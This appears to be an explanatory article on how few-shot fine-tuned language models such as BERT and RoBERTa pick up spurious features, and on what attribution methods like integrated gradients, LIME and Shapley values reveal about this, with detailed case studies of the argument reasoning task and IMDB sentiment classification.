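# Spurious Features in Few-Shot Fine-Tuning of Language Models and What Explanations Reveal

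## Few-shot fine-tuning, spurious features and attribution methods

Few-shot fine-tuning updates the weights of a pretrained language model using a very small labelled set, from a handful of examples to a few hundred. The aim is usually to turn a general model into a classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The method is attractive because labels are expensive and take expert time to produce, and a few dozen examples can substantially raise accuracy on unseen text. But many rules besides the intended one can fit a set of ten or thirty texts. Some of those rules rely on spurious features, which are parts of the input that predict the label in the training data but have no bearing on the task. Accuracy alone is often not enough to detect this reliance. Attribution methods, which score each piece of the input by how much it contributed to a prediction, are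 one of the main tools for detecting it.

### Pretrained models and two ways of fine-tuning them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of whole words and fragments of rarer words. It turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each position takes in information from the others.

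Much of the research on this subject uses two such models. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a Google model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and, in its smaller version, 110 million weights. Its pretraining needs no labels. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens in a passage from books or Wikipedia, hides most of them, and trains the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. A second pretraining task was to judge whether one passage followed another. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the architecture but trained for longer on ten times as much text (160 gigabytes against 16), dropped the second task, drew a fresh pattern of hidden tokens each time a passage was used, and enlarged the vocabulary to about 50,000. Both models are tiny by present standards, so fine-tuning hundreds of copies to compare them takes little compute.

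BERT's input also contains special tokens that don't represent words. CLS, short for "classification", comes first in every input, and the vector at its position in the last layer is used as a summary of the whole text. SEP, the separator, marks where a text ends, which matters when the task involves a pair of sentences. Attribution methods can also score these tokens, although no reader would count them as evidence.

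Standard fine-tuning adds a classification head, a new output layer that multiplies the CLS vector by a grid of weights and converts the results into one probability per label. These weights start at random values and are trained together with the rest of the model. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) point out in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* that the new weights are hard to learn from a small dataset. For example, the large version of RoBERTa has vectors with 1,024 entries, so a two-label head adds 2,048 weights, which must be learned from 32 examples.

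Prompt-based fine-tuning avoids the new layer by turning the task into word prediction, which the model was pretrained to do. The review "No reason to watch it." becomes "No reason to watch it. It was ___.", and the classifier compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. It uses only pretrained weights, so it can make predictions before training on any labeled examples. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the correct word.

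Gao and colleagues trained on 16 examples per label and averaged accuracy over five random draws of the training data. On SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, the prompt-based method reached 92.7%, against 81.4% with a new head. The gap was wider on a harder task with three labels, 77.2% against 48.4%. Using "cat" and "dog" as the SST-2 label words instead of "great" and "terrible" still gave 91.5%, though swapping "great" and "terrible" cut accuracy to 83.2%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from reusing the pretrained output layer and not from the meaning of the label words. However, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, found that prompt-based models also come to rely on a spurious feature, word overlap between two sentences, as the labelled set grows.

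### Chance correlation and collection bias

A feature that is irrelevant to the task can correlate with a label by chance, because the sample is small, or through collection bias, because of how people made the dataset. More data weakens chance correlations, but collection bias needs a different remedy because it persists in data collected the same way.

In a small training set, a word can match the labels by chance. For example, a word unrelated to sentiment, such as "Tuesday", might occur in exactly three of ten film reviews, where five reviews are positive and five negative. There are 120 ways to pick the three reviews. All three are positive in ten of these, and all three are negative in another ten. The word therefore has a 20/120 chance, or about 17%, of appearing in only one class and looking like a perfect predictor. If the ten reviews share sixty such words, on average ten of them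 will appear in only one class.

The same calculation for other cases gives the following.

| Reviews (half per label) | Reviews containing the word | Probability that all carry one label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 44% |
| 10 | 3 | 17% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 3 | 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 30 | about 3 in a trillion |

A word that appears in 30% of reviews can plausibly be a false predictor in a set of ten, but almost never in a set of a hundred. Larger sets still contain some accidental predictors, because a word that appears in only three of a hundred reviews has a 24% chance of looking like a perfect predictor. Such a rare word can mislead a classifier only on the few texts that contain it, whereas the accidental predictors in a ten-review set include words common enough to affect a large share of later predictions.

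In an experiment from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers deliberately introduced collection bias by keeping only positive restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that did not. A model trained on the resulting 4,038 examples learned to predict positive sentiment whenever a review mentioned ambiance. It would have learned the same association from ten times as many reviews filtered the same way.

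Spurious correlations are more often unintended. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers who had to write a contradicting sentence often just negated the first one. As *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes, negation words therefore correlate with the "contradiction" label in crowdsourced data, but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

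### Why single-word correlations surface as data grows

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) described collection bias mathematically. They make the strong assumption that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label on its own. Even "amazing" can follow a negation or appear in a sarcastic review. A competency problem is a task that meets this condition exactly, so if there are two labels, each is equally probable given any one word.

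Real datasets depart from the condition because the people who write or select the texts have habits. Gardner and colleagues model a habit as rejection. A person draws an example from an ideal, unbiased source. If it contains a certain word and has the negative label, the person discards it with probability *r* and draws again. For every positive example with the word that survives, only 1 − *r* negative ones do, and the positive share among texts containing the word becomes

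1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

The share is 0.5 with no bias and 0.526 with *r* = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as *r* approaches 1. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so further sampling from the same process cannot remove the correlation.

Size does decide whether anyone can detect it. A standard test for a proportion declares a word suspicious when its observed share exceeds

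1/2 + *z* / (2√*n*),

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs and *z* sets how strict the test is. At *z* = 2, a word with 100 occurrences has to reach a share of 0.60, and a word with 10,000 occurrences only 0.51. The mild bias of *r* = 0.1 crosses the line at about 1,400 occurrences. For a word that occurs three times the threshold lies above 1, so even a perfect split counts for nothing, in keeping with the one-in-six chance worked out above.

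Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a large inference dataset, and corrected for testing all 28,000 words in its vocabulary. A large number of words failed, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to" (tied to the neutral label) and "there" and "near" (tied to entailment, the label for a sentence that follows from the first). When they repeated the analysis on 24% of the data, far fewer words failed.

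Gardner and colleagues then tested whether trained models had picked up these correlations by feeding them one word at a time. A model trained on SNLI gave "entailment" an average probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 words least tied to it. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, the gap was only 2.2 points. They attribute the difference to the amount of data, which is plausible, but they used a different model for each dataset, which could also explain it. They also acknowledge that a one-word input is unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the word in context.

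Small datasets are no safer. Thirty reviews from a biased source carry the same expected bias as thirty thousand, but no test can detect it in so few. Small datasets also contain much stronger correlations that arise by chance. A feature can occur with the same label in three out of three reviews, whereas the habit in the example shifted the share only from 0.50 to 0.526.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, raises a serious objection to the assumption behind competency problems. In data where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews, the two correlations are equally spurious by the standard of Gardner and colleagues. But in the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein built a toy grammar of such sentences and showed that every word is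 uninformative only if topics and negations are perfectly balanced across the labels, which is almost never true of real text. A correlation is therefore a reason to suspect a feature, but deciding which correlated features are irrelevant requires knowledge of the task. This seems right, and the definition of a spurious feature at the start of this section depends on such knowledge.

Some features do not fit even that definition. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish a feature's necessity, which is how likely the label is to change if one replaces the feature, from its sufficiency, which is how likely the label is to appear if one adds the feature to an example that had neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a sound classifier should ignore it. The word "not" scores low on sufficiency but is often necessary,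 since one can't tell whether "the differential will ___ grow" contradicts another sentence without knowing if "not" fills the gap. Word overlap is the same kind of feature as "not". With such features, a classifier goes wrong when it predicts the label from the feature alone and ignores the rest of the sentence.

### Why a model may take the easier feature

When an intended feature and a spurious one both fit every training example, the labels can't distinguish them, and what the model learns depends on its tendencies from pretraining. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two quantities predict which feature the model will use. The first is how easily a classifier can extract each feature from the model's internal vectors. The second is how many training examples show the spurious feature without the intended one, since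 these are evidence against the spurious feature.

They measured extractability using minimum description length. A researcher trains a classifier to detect the feature on successively larger portions of the data, and adds up the bits needed to transmit the correct labels given the classifier's predictions at each stage. If the classifier learns the feature from few examples, the total is small and the feature is easy to extract.

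A first experiment used a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was just as simple (the presence of the number 1), one counterexample per thousand training examples was enough for the network to ignore the 2 completely. Another intended feature, that the first number equals the last, had a description length about a thousand times that of the spurious feature. In that case, the network still made errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

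The second experiment fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences, using 20 datasets that each paired a grammatical rule with a spurious cue, such as sentence length or a particular opening word. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed to classify almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, the models followed it even without counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues caution that this correlation does not establish causation, because they did not change a feature's extractability and test whether the models' behaviour changed as a result.

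Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, asked where such preferences come from. They wrote 20 classification tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature always agree during training. In one task, every positive training sentence has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the". In the test sentences, the two features disagree. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

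Nearly all the models could learn a feature, linguistic or superficial, when it was the only one in the task. When both kinds of feature predicted the label, models with up to a billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa tended to follow the linguistic one, with many exceptions. It usually ignored a perfect correlation with the word "the", but ignored capital letters at the start of every word much less often. A few counterexamples could switch a model to the linguistic feature, and models with more pretraining needed fewer. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalisation, ten counterexamples among 10,000 sentences were enough for the public RoBERTa, while models pretrained on 100 million or a billion words needed a hundred.

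Few-shot sets are unlikely to include rare counterexamples. If one text in a thousand is a counterexample, a random set of 32 texts has about a 3% chance of containing any. Neither study tested whether one counterexample among 32 texts would have the same effect as ten among 10,000.

The pattern also appears in image models and with other training methods. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work in which image networks favoured whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to extract from the untrained network, and sometimes chose an easy feature over a more predictive one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the result to models that learn from rewards.

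Larger and more heavily trained models still have this problem. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), language models that had gone through many rounds of training still associated grammatical patterns with subject areas because the two had occurred together in their data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples carried a spurious correlation. Performance was often worse at 90%, though not on every task, and no method was best on all tasks.

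### How attribution methods work

An attribution method takes one input and one prediction and scores each token's contribution to that prediction. Common methods define contribution differently.

Attention weights require no extra computation. In each layer, every position distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it draws information from, and the CLS position's weights show how much it gives to each word. A large weight shows that information flowed from a word, but not whether that information raised or lowered the prediction, or affected it at all.

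The gradient norm measures how sensitive the model's output is to a token. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the token's embedding. In the smaller BERT an embedding has 768 numbers, so the method reduces 768 slopes to one score by taking the length of the gradient vector. Because a length is never negative, the score does not show which label the token supports. A variant called gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products, so its score can be positive or negative.

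Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Imagine a model with one input *x*, whose output rises in step with *x* until both reach 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero and the gradient method gives the input no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. The method picks a baseline that represents missing information, moves in small steps from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

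$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the model's output, *x* the input, *b* the baseline and α the fraction of the path covered. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The score is the average slope, 0.5, times the distance, 2, which equals 1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general rule that the scores of all inputs add up to that difference.

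In practice, a sum approximates the integral. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and the choice of baseline remains an open question. For text, the baseline may be a vector of zeros or the embedding of a padding or mask token, and this choice can change the scores.

LIME treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the text with random subsets of tokens deleted or masked, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which tokens are present. A token's weight in that formula is its score. Copies closer to the original normally count for more in the fit.

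Shapley values were devised to divide a team's joint payoff fairly among its members. To apply them to a model's input, one adds the tokens to an empty input one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each token's changes over all possible orders. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a probability of "positive" of 0.50 for the empty input, 0.60 for "film" alone, 0.80 for "great" alone and 0.85 for "great film".

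If "great" is added first, it contributes 0.30 (from 0.50 to 0.80). If it is added after "film", it contributes 0.25 (from 0.60 to 0.85). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. The word "film" contributes 0.10 when added first and 0.05 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.075. The two Shapley values sum to 0.35, the full change from 0.50 to 0.85. Deleting each word separately from the full phrase would assign 0.25 to "great" and 0.05 to "film", leaving 0.05 unassigned.

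The number of possible orders grows from two for two tokens to 3,628,800 for ten, so Sampling Shapley averages over a random selection of orders, which introduces some sampling error into its scores. It also shares a weakness with LIME: both query the model on altered text unlike anything in its training data, and the model may behave oddly on such text.

Giving each token a single score also obscures interactions between tokens. The meaning of "not good" depends on the two words together, but such a method has to split their joint effect between them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features. Word overlap is even harder to show with per-token scores because it is a relation between two sentences, not a property of any single token.

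### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model uses, and plausible to the extent that it matches the words people consider relevant. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a classifier labels a review positive because it contains "the", a faithful attribution map highlights "the", even though a map that highlights "excellent" would be more plausible. Agreement with human judgement is therefore a poor way to choose a method for finding spurious features, which requires faithful explanations even when they look wrong. However, an odd highlight doesn't prove that the model relies on a spurious feature, since it may come from a flaw in the method instead.

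Attribution methods disagree enough that the choice between them matters. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows one film-review sentence with four sets of scores for the same BERT model. The gradient norm ranks the token "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME both rank it lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of reacting to famous names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method. Each method also has different versions. Bastings and colleagues count eight configurations of integrated gradients alone, which differ in baseline, number of steps and whether the calculation starts from the final probability or from the raw score before it.

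One common measure of faithfulness is how far the probability of the predicted label falls as the highest-scoring tokens are deleted step by step. In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) used this measure and judged sampling Shapley more faithful than integrated gradients, attention weights and a method based on learned word masks. They then used sampling Shapley to examine models including a BERT model trained on nine film reviews. The measure somewhat favours sampling Shapley, because Shapley values are themselves calculated from the effects of adding and removing tokens. A more independent check requires a model known beforehand to rely on a particular token, which researchers can arrange by planting the token themselves.

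## Argument comprehension and the word "not"

Researchers can sometimes show, without any attribution method, that a classifier relies on spurious features. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this for a BERT model that had come within three points of human accuracy on a reasoning test after training on 1,210 examples. They found words in the answer options that predicted the label, the strongest being "not", and rebuilt the test so that these words no longer helped. Accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance level.

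### The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built the test from reader comments on the debate pages of the *New York Times*. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that lets a reason support a claim. If someone argues that you should take an umbrella because it is raining, the warrant is that getting wet is bad. The classifier has to pick the right warrant in items like this one:

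- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: Nobody is forced to use Google.
- First warrant: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- Second warrant: All other search engines redirect to Google.

The first warrant is correct. If every other search engine sent its users to Google, the freedom to choose would make no difference, and the reason would support the opposite claim. In every item, the wrong warrant connects the same reason to the negated claim.

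The dataset has 1,970 items, split by the year of the debate into 1,210 for training, 316 for validation and 444 for testing. To see how hard the task is for people, Habernal and colleagues gave ten test questions each to 173 participants, who averaged 79.8%. Those with extensive training in reasoning or logic averaged 90.9%. The best of the researchers' own neural networks reached 56.0%. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) describes a public contest held the next year, in which many of the 21 systems barely beat chance and the best scored 71.2%.

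Niven and Kao fine-tuned the large version of BERT with a standard classification head. The model scores each warrant separately, reading it together with the reason and claim, and picks the one with the higher score. A word that raises the score of whichever warrant contains it can therefore decide the answer. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the best accuracy was 77.0% and the median 71.2%. Five runs failed to train and stayed near chance.

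Niven and Kao thought these scores were too good. Solving the Google item requires some knowledge of search engines and how consumer choice relates to monopoly, which the training data did not provide.

### Applicability, productivity and coverage

To find out what the warrants gave away, Niven and Kao looked for cues, meaning words or word pairs that appear in one of the two warrants but not in the other. They defined three measures:

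- The applicability of a cue, α, is the number of items in which exactly one warrant contains it.
- Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the cue is the correct one.
- Its coverage, ξ, is α / *n*, where *n* is the number of items in the dataset.

Three items from the dataset show how the counting works. In the Google item, "not" appears only in the correct warrant. In an item about whether marijuana is a gateway drug, "not" appears only in the wrong warrant, "milk is not marijuana", while the correct one is "milk is similar to marijuana". In an item about Russia, the warrants differ over whether Russia's objectives are the same as those of the US or opposite, and neither contains "not". For these three items, "not" has an applicability of 2, a productivity of 1/2 and a coverage of 2/3.

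With two options, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 1/2. The figures below are for "not", the strongest single-word cue that Niven and Kao found. The applicability figures are approximations calculated from the coverage.

| Part of the dataset | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 800 | 65% | 66% |
| Validation | 140 | 62% | 44% |
| Test | 340 | 52% | 77% |

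Over the whole dataset, productivity (π) is 61% and coverage (ξ) is 64%. A classifier that always chose the warrant with "not", and guessed whenever the word didn't separate the two warrants, would have an expected accuracy of ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2. This comes to 60% on the training set but less than 52% on the test set.

The word "not" cannot by itself explain a test accuracy of 77%. Niven and Kao describe it as one of many cues, along with common words such as "is", "do" and "are" and pairs such as "will not". On the items that were easy for each model, BERT depended on "not" less than two simpler models did. They took this as a sign that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler cues.

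### Training on partial inputs

Word counts can show that cues exist, but not that a classifier can use them. Niven and Kao therefore trained BERT on items with parts missing. Without the claim or the reason, a warrant has no complete argument to fit, so accuracy should stay at 50% unless the remaining text contains cues.

| What BERT saw | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
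| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |

BERT's best run reached 71.2% with only the warrants as input. Including the reason raised the best result by four points, and including the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these two gains to the warrants-only score to account for the full 77%.

That sum is not very convincing, because gains from separate experiments need not add up and the best of 20 runs is a noisy figure. The medians even fall when BERT sees more of the item, probably because many of those runs failed to train. The partial-input results do show that BERT can get most of its accuracy without seeing an argument at all. They don't show whether the last few points of accuracy reflect some comprehension.

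### Balancing the dataset

The task's design offers a way to settle this, because the wrong warrant always supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes the wrong answer right. Niven and Kao added a copy of every validation and test item, with the claim negated and the reason and warrants unchanged. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", and the correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. The copies act as a challenge set (test examples in which a suspected spurious feature gives the wrong answer) for any cue that worked in the originals.

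Balancing in this way leaves every warrant cue with no predictive value. If "not" marks the correct warrant in *h* of its α applicable items, it marks the correct warrant in α − *h* of the copies. Its productivity over both is (*h* + α − *h*) / 2α, or 1/2. The same is true of any combination of words in the reason and warrants, because a classifier that ignores the claim gives the same answer to an item and its copy, and so gets one of the two right.

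On the balanced test set, BERT's best run scored 53.3% and its median run 50.5%. The best of twenty classifiers guessing at random on 888 items would also score about 53%. BERT scored this low even though Niven and Kao selected each run's final weights by accuracy on balanced validation data, which favoured any version of the model that had learned to use the claim. If BERT still got about 71% of the original items right, it must have got only about 30% of the copies right, which means it mostly chose the same warrant whether the claim was affirmed or denied.

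In notes to a corrected version of the paper, Niven and Kao explain that they had trained BERT only on the original claims. They also fixed a bug in how their code set the random seeds and reran the experiments. The best run then scored 77.5% on the original test set and 53.9% on the balanced one.

Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" is well supported for a model trained on the original data, but it doesn't follow that BERT could learn nothing from better data. When the training set also included negated claims, BERT scored above chance on the balanced test. Niven and Kao attribute this to cues that combine words in the claim with words in the warrant, but they report no figures for that setup, and some real learning could produce the same result.

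Niven and Kao used only word counts and test scores, without looking inside the model, so a flaw in an attribution method could not have produced this evidence. They measured how well a cue predicted the label, and accuracy collapsed when they neutralised it along with the other warrant cues. But because balancing disables all those cues at once, it cannot show how much any one of them mattered. The 52% productivity of "not" on the test set suggests that the model relied mostly on other words or combinations of words.

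Neutralising cues does not always ruin a model's performance. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) describes a similar experiment on COPA, a dataset with 500 training items. Each item gives a premise, such as "The woman hummed to herself", and asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect. RoBERTa scored 59.6% when given only the two options, so COPA also contains cues. To balance the training set, the researchers took each item and wrote a second premise that made the wrong option right.

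BERT scored 76.5% after training on the original items and 74.5% after training on the balanced set, while RoBERTa rose from 87.7% to 89.0%. This experiment changed the training data and kept the original test set, the reverse of what Niven and Kao did, so its scores are not directly comparable with theirs. Still, the BERT model trained on the original items got 71.9% on the test items that a model could not reliably solve from the options alone, so it had learned something besides the cues.

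### Collection bias or chance

The correlation between "not" and the correct warrant is much too strong to be due to chance. If the word were equally likely to appear in either warrant, its productivity over 800 training items would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The observed 65% is more than eight standard errors above 50%, a larger gap than we would expect to find by chance even after searching thousands of words. The most widespread cue in COPA, the word "a", has a productivity of 57.5% over 106 items, which is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50% and could easily be due to chance.

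BERT's accuracy when given only the warrants also points to bias in how the data was collected. The median run got 67.5% of the test items right, and those items came from debates in a later year. Accidental patterns in the training set would not help with new items.

A likely source of the bias is the order in which crowd workers wrote the warrants. They first wrote the wrong one, which explained how the reason could support the opposite claim, and then changed it as little as possible to make it support the real claim. Often the smallest change that reverses a sentence is to add or remove a negation, which would explain why "not" so often appears in only one warrant of a pair. If the first sentence was usually affirmative, the negation would tend to end up in the second, correct one. This is a conjecture, and some pairs have the negation in the wrong warrant instead. In one, the wrong warrant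 "most house cats don't face enemies" became the correct "most house cats face enemies".

Habernal and colleagues had suspected that the editing left traces. One of their baselines, a simple language model, chose the less probable warrant, on the theory that an edited sentence would be slightly less coherent. It scored 61.7% on the validation set but 50.0% on the test set. The productivity of "not" fell similarly, from 62% to 52%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 65% in the training set and 52% in the test set, so the habit probably varied with the topics or the workers. A collection bias can therefore be stronger in one part of a dataset than in another.

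### Later models

The collapse to 50% was found in BERT. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested several models on both versions of the task without fine-tuning them. For each of the two warrants, they joined the reason, the warrant and the claim into one passage. They counted the passage whose words had the higher average probability under the model as its answer. A model cannot learn a cue from labels in this setup, because it is not trained on any.

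On the balanced version, BERT scored 51.7%, XLNet (another pretrained model of that period) 57.0% and RoBERTa 59.9%, each in its large size. On the original version, RoBERTa scored lower, at 54.3%, and BERT scored 47.7%, slightly below chance. Perhaps the edited, correct warrants tend to be a little less probable, a handicap that balancing cancels.

Newer models do far better, at least on the original version. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a written instruction, again without fine-tuning. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.865 from the instruction alone and 0.908 with four solved examples in the prompt. Qwen3-32B scored 0.850 and 0.876. The scores are macro F1, which is close to accuracy when both labels are about equally common, so both models are above the untrained human average and near the trained one.

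Scores fell to 0.549 for Llama and 0.673 for Qwen with step-by-step prompting, but the drop may have little to do with comprehension. Llama sometimes did not follow the required answer format. Qwen reached its token limit on 78% of the benchmark's argument-reasoning items, and Ajjour and colleagues assigned random answers to those items.

The cues that misled BERT probably don't explain the high scores. Relying on the word "not" gives less than 52% accuracy on this test set, and BERT needed 1,210 labelled items to learn the wider set of warrant cues, so four examples could hardly teach them. Memorisation is a more serious possibility, because the items and their answers have been public for years and may have been in the pretraining data. The balanced version would help test this, because a model that had memorised only the original answers would tend to repeat them when the claim was negated.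 Ajjour and colleagues used only the original version.

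## Sentiment classification from nine film reviews

BERT needed 1,210 labelled items to pick up the cues in the argument task. In 2022, Chen and colleagues trained it on as few as nine film reviews and used attribution scores to examine what it had learned. They concluded that few-shot models gain accuracy from features unrelated to the task, such as stop words (very common words like "the" or "of"), and from shallow patterns such as word overlap. For sentiment, their figures support a weaker claim. BERT classifies poorly after nine reviews, and its attributions show little sign of sentiment words, but by 99 reviews it classifies well and words like "bad" and "great" are among its highest-scoring tokens.

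### Design and accuracy

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of a training set of 19,992 positive and negative film reviews from IMDB. They report that the smallest sample had nine reviews, so they must have rounded down. Rounding the others the same way gives 19, 99 and 199. They tested each model on 24,986 other IMDB reviews, and on 38,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses to see whether the learning carried over to a different subject. All results are averages over five runs.

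The table shows accuracy, with prediction bias in brackets. Prediction bias is the gap between the label balance of a model's predictions and that of the test data. A value near 1 here means the model gives almost every review the same label.

| Training reviews | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Yelp | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.73% (0.97) | 49.86% (0.98) | 50.17% (1.00) | 50.00% (1.00) |
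| 9 | 60.31% (0.41) | 61.61% (0.09) | 58.11% (0.61) | 58.47% (0.71) |
| 19 | 70.76% (0.13) | 67.11% (0.41) | 78.58% (0.10) | 76.59% (0.37) |
| 99 | 84.71% (0.05) | 88.19% (0.08) | 89.56% (0.01) | 92.54% (0.08) |
| 199 | 85.46% (0.05) | 89.09% (0.03) | 90.34% (0.01) | 93.76% (0.01) |

On IMDB, BERT gains about ten points from the first nine reviews, another ten from the next ten, and fourteen from the next eighty. The last hundred add less than one point. With 99 or more training reviews, both models do better on Yelp than on the film reviews they trained on. Length may be part of the reason, because the models received at most 256 tokens of each text. The average IMDB review has 268 words, so many film reviews were cut off, while the average Yelp review has only 138.

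Chen and colleagues report neither the spread across the five runs nor how many of the nine reviews were positive, and both matter for interpreting the result. Ingle, Tripathi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Characteristics of a Transformer in a Few-Shot Setup*, averaged over five different draws of the training data because results from so few examples can vary a lot with the draw. An average of 60% could come from one run at 80% and four near 55%. A random draw of nine reviews from balanced data gives the most even split possible, five to four, only about half the time, and in 18% of draws one label gets at least seven of the nine.

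Chen and colleagues also do not say how many passes they made through the nine reviews. They used a single learning rate, 0.00001, and fed the model eight reviews at a time, so each pass changed the weights only twice. Ingle and colleagues trained for up to ten passes and tried learning rates up to ten times as high, choosing the best on a small validation set. The BERT model trained on nine reviews may therefore have been undertrained, which would produce low accuracy even without a spurious feature.

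### Prediction bias

To calculate prediction bias, Chen and colleagues find the label that the model predicts most often and the one that it predicts least often. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of predictions for these labels, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ the numbers of test examples that truly have them, the bias is

$$PB = \left|\frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1 + T_2} - \frac{D_1 - D_2}{D_1 + D_2}\right|$$

The value is 0 when the predictions have the same balance as the data. It can reach 1 on a balanced test set, and 2 only when every example has one label and the model always predicts the other.

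For example, RoBERTa without fine-tuning classified all 24,986 reviews in the IMDB test set as positive, when 12,535 were positive and 12,451 were negative. The first fraction is therefore 24,986 / 24,986, or 1, and the second is 84 / 24,986, or 0.003. The bias is 0.997, which rounds to the reported 1.00. The accuracy of 50.17% equals the share of positive reviews because the model always answered "positive".

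BERT was almost as one-sided. Its bias of 0.97 implies that it classified about 1.3% of the reviews, or around 330, as negative. Its accuracy was slightly below the share of positive reviews, so most of those negative predictions were wrong.

Prediction bias measures only how evenly a model's predictions are split between the labels. Labelling each review by coin toss would bring it close to 0, with accuracy at 50%, so a drop in bias is not evidence that a model has learned. A high bias does limit accuracy, however. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) gives the limit for two labels and balanced data as 1 − (*g* − 1/2), where *g* is the share of predictions that go to the label predicted more often. This equals 1 − *PB*/2, where *PB* is the prediction bias.

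The ceiling is 51.5% for the untrained BERT and 79.5% for the nine-review BERT. The nine-review BERT achieved 60.31%, so the lopsided balance alone accounts for about half of its errors. If it predicted "positive" more often than "negative" in all five runs, the two averages imply that it correctly labelled about 81% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones.

The bias can rise as training data grows. On Yelp, BERT's bias rose from 0.09 with nine reviews to 0.41 with 19, while its accuracy went up by more than five points.

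### The untrained classification head

The one-sided predictions at zero reviews probably come from the classification head, although Chen and colleagues describe them as a bias of the pretrained models. A pretrained BERT has no output for "positive" or "negative", so it needs an added head to classify a review. The paper does not describe the head, but it concerns direct fine-tuning without prompts, where the standard head starts from random weights. Nothing in those weights connects either output to the meaning of its label. If someone swapped the names of the two outputs before the test, the same model would favour "negative".

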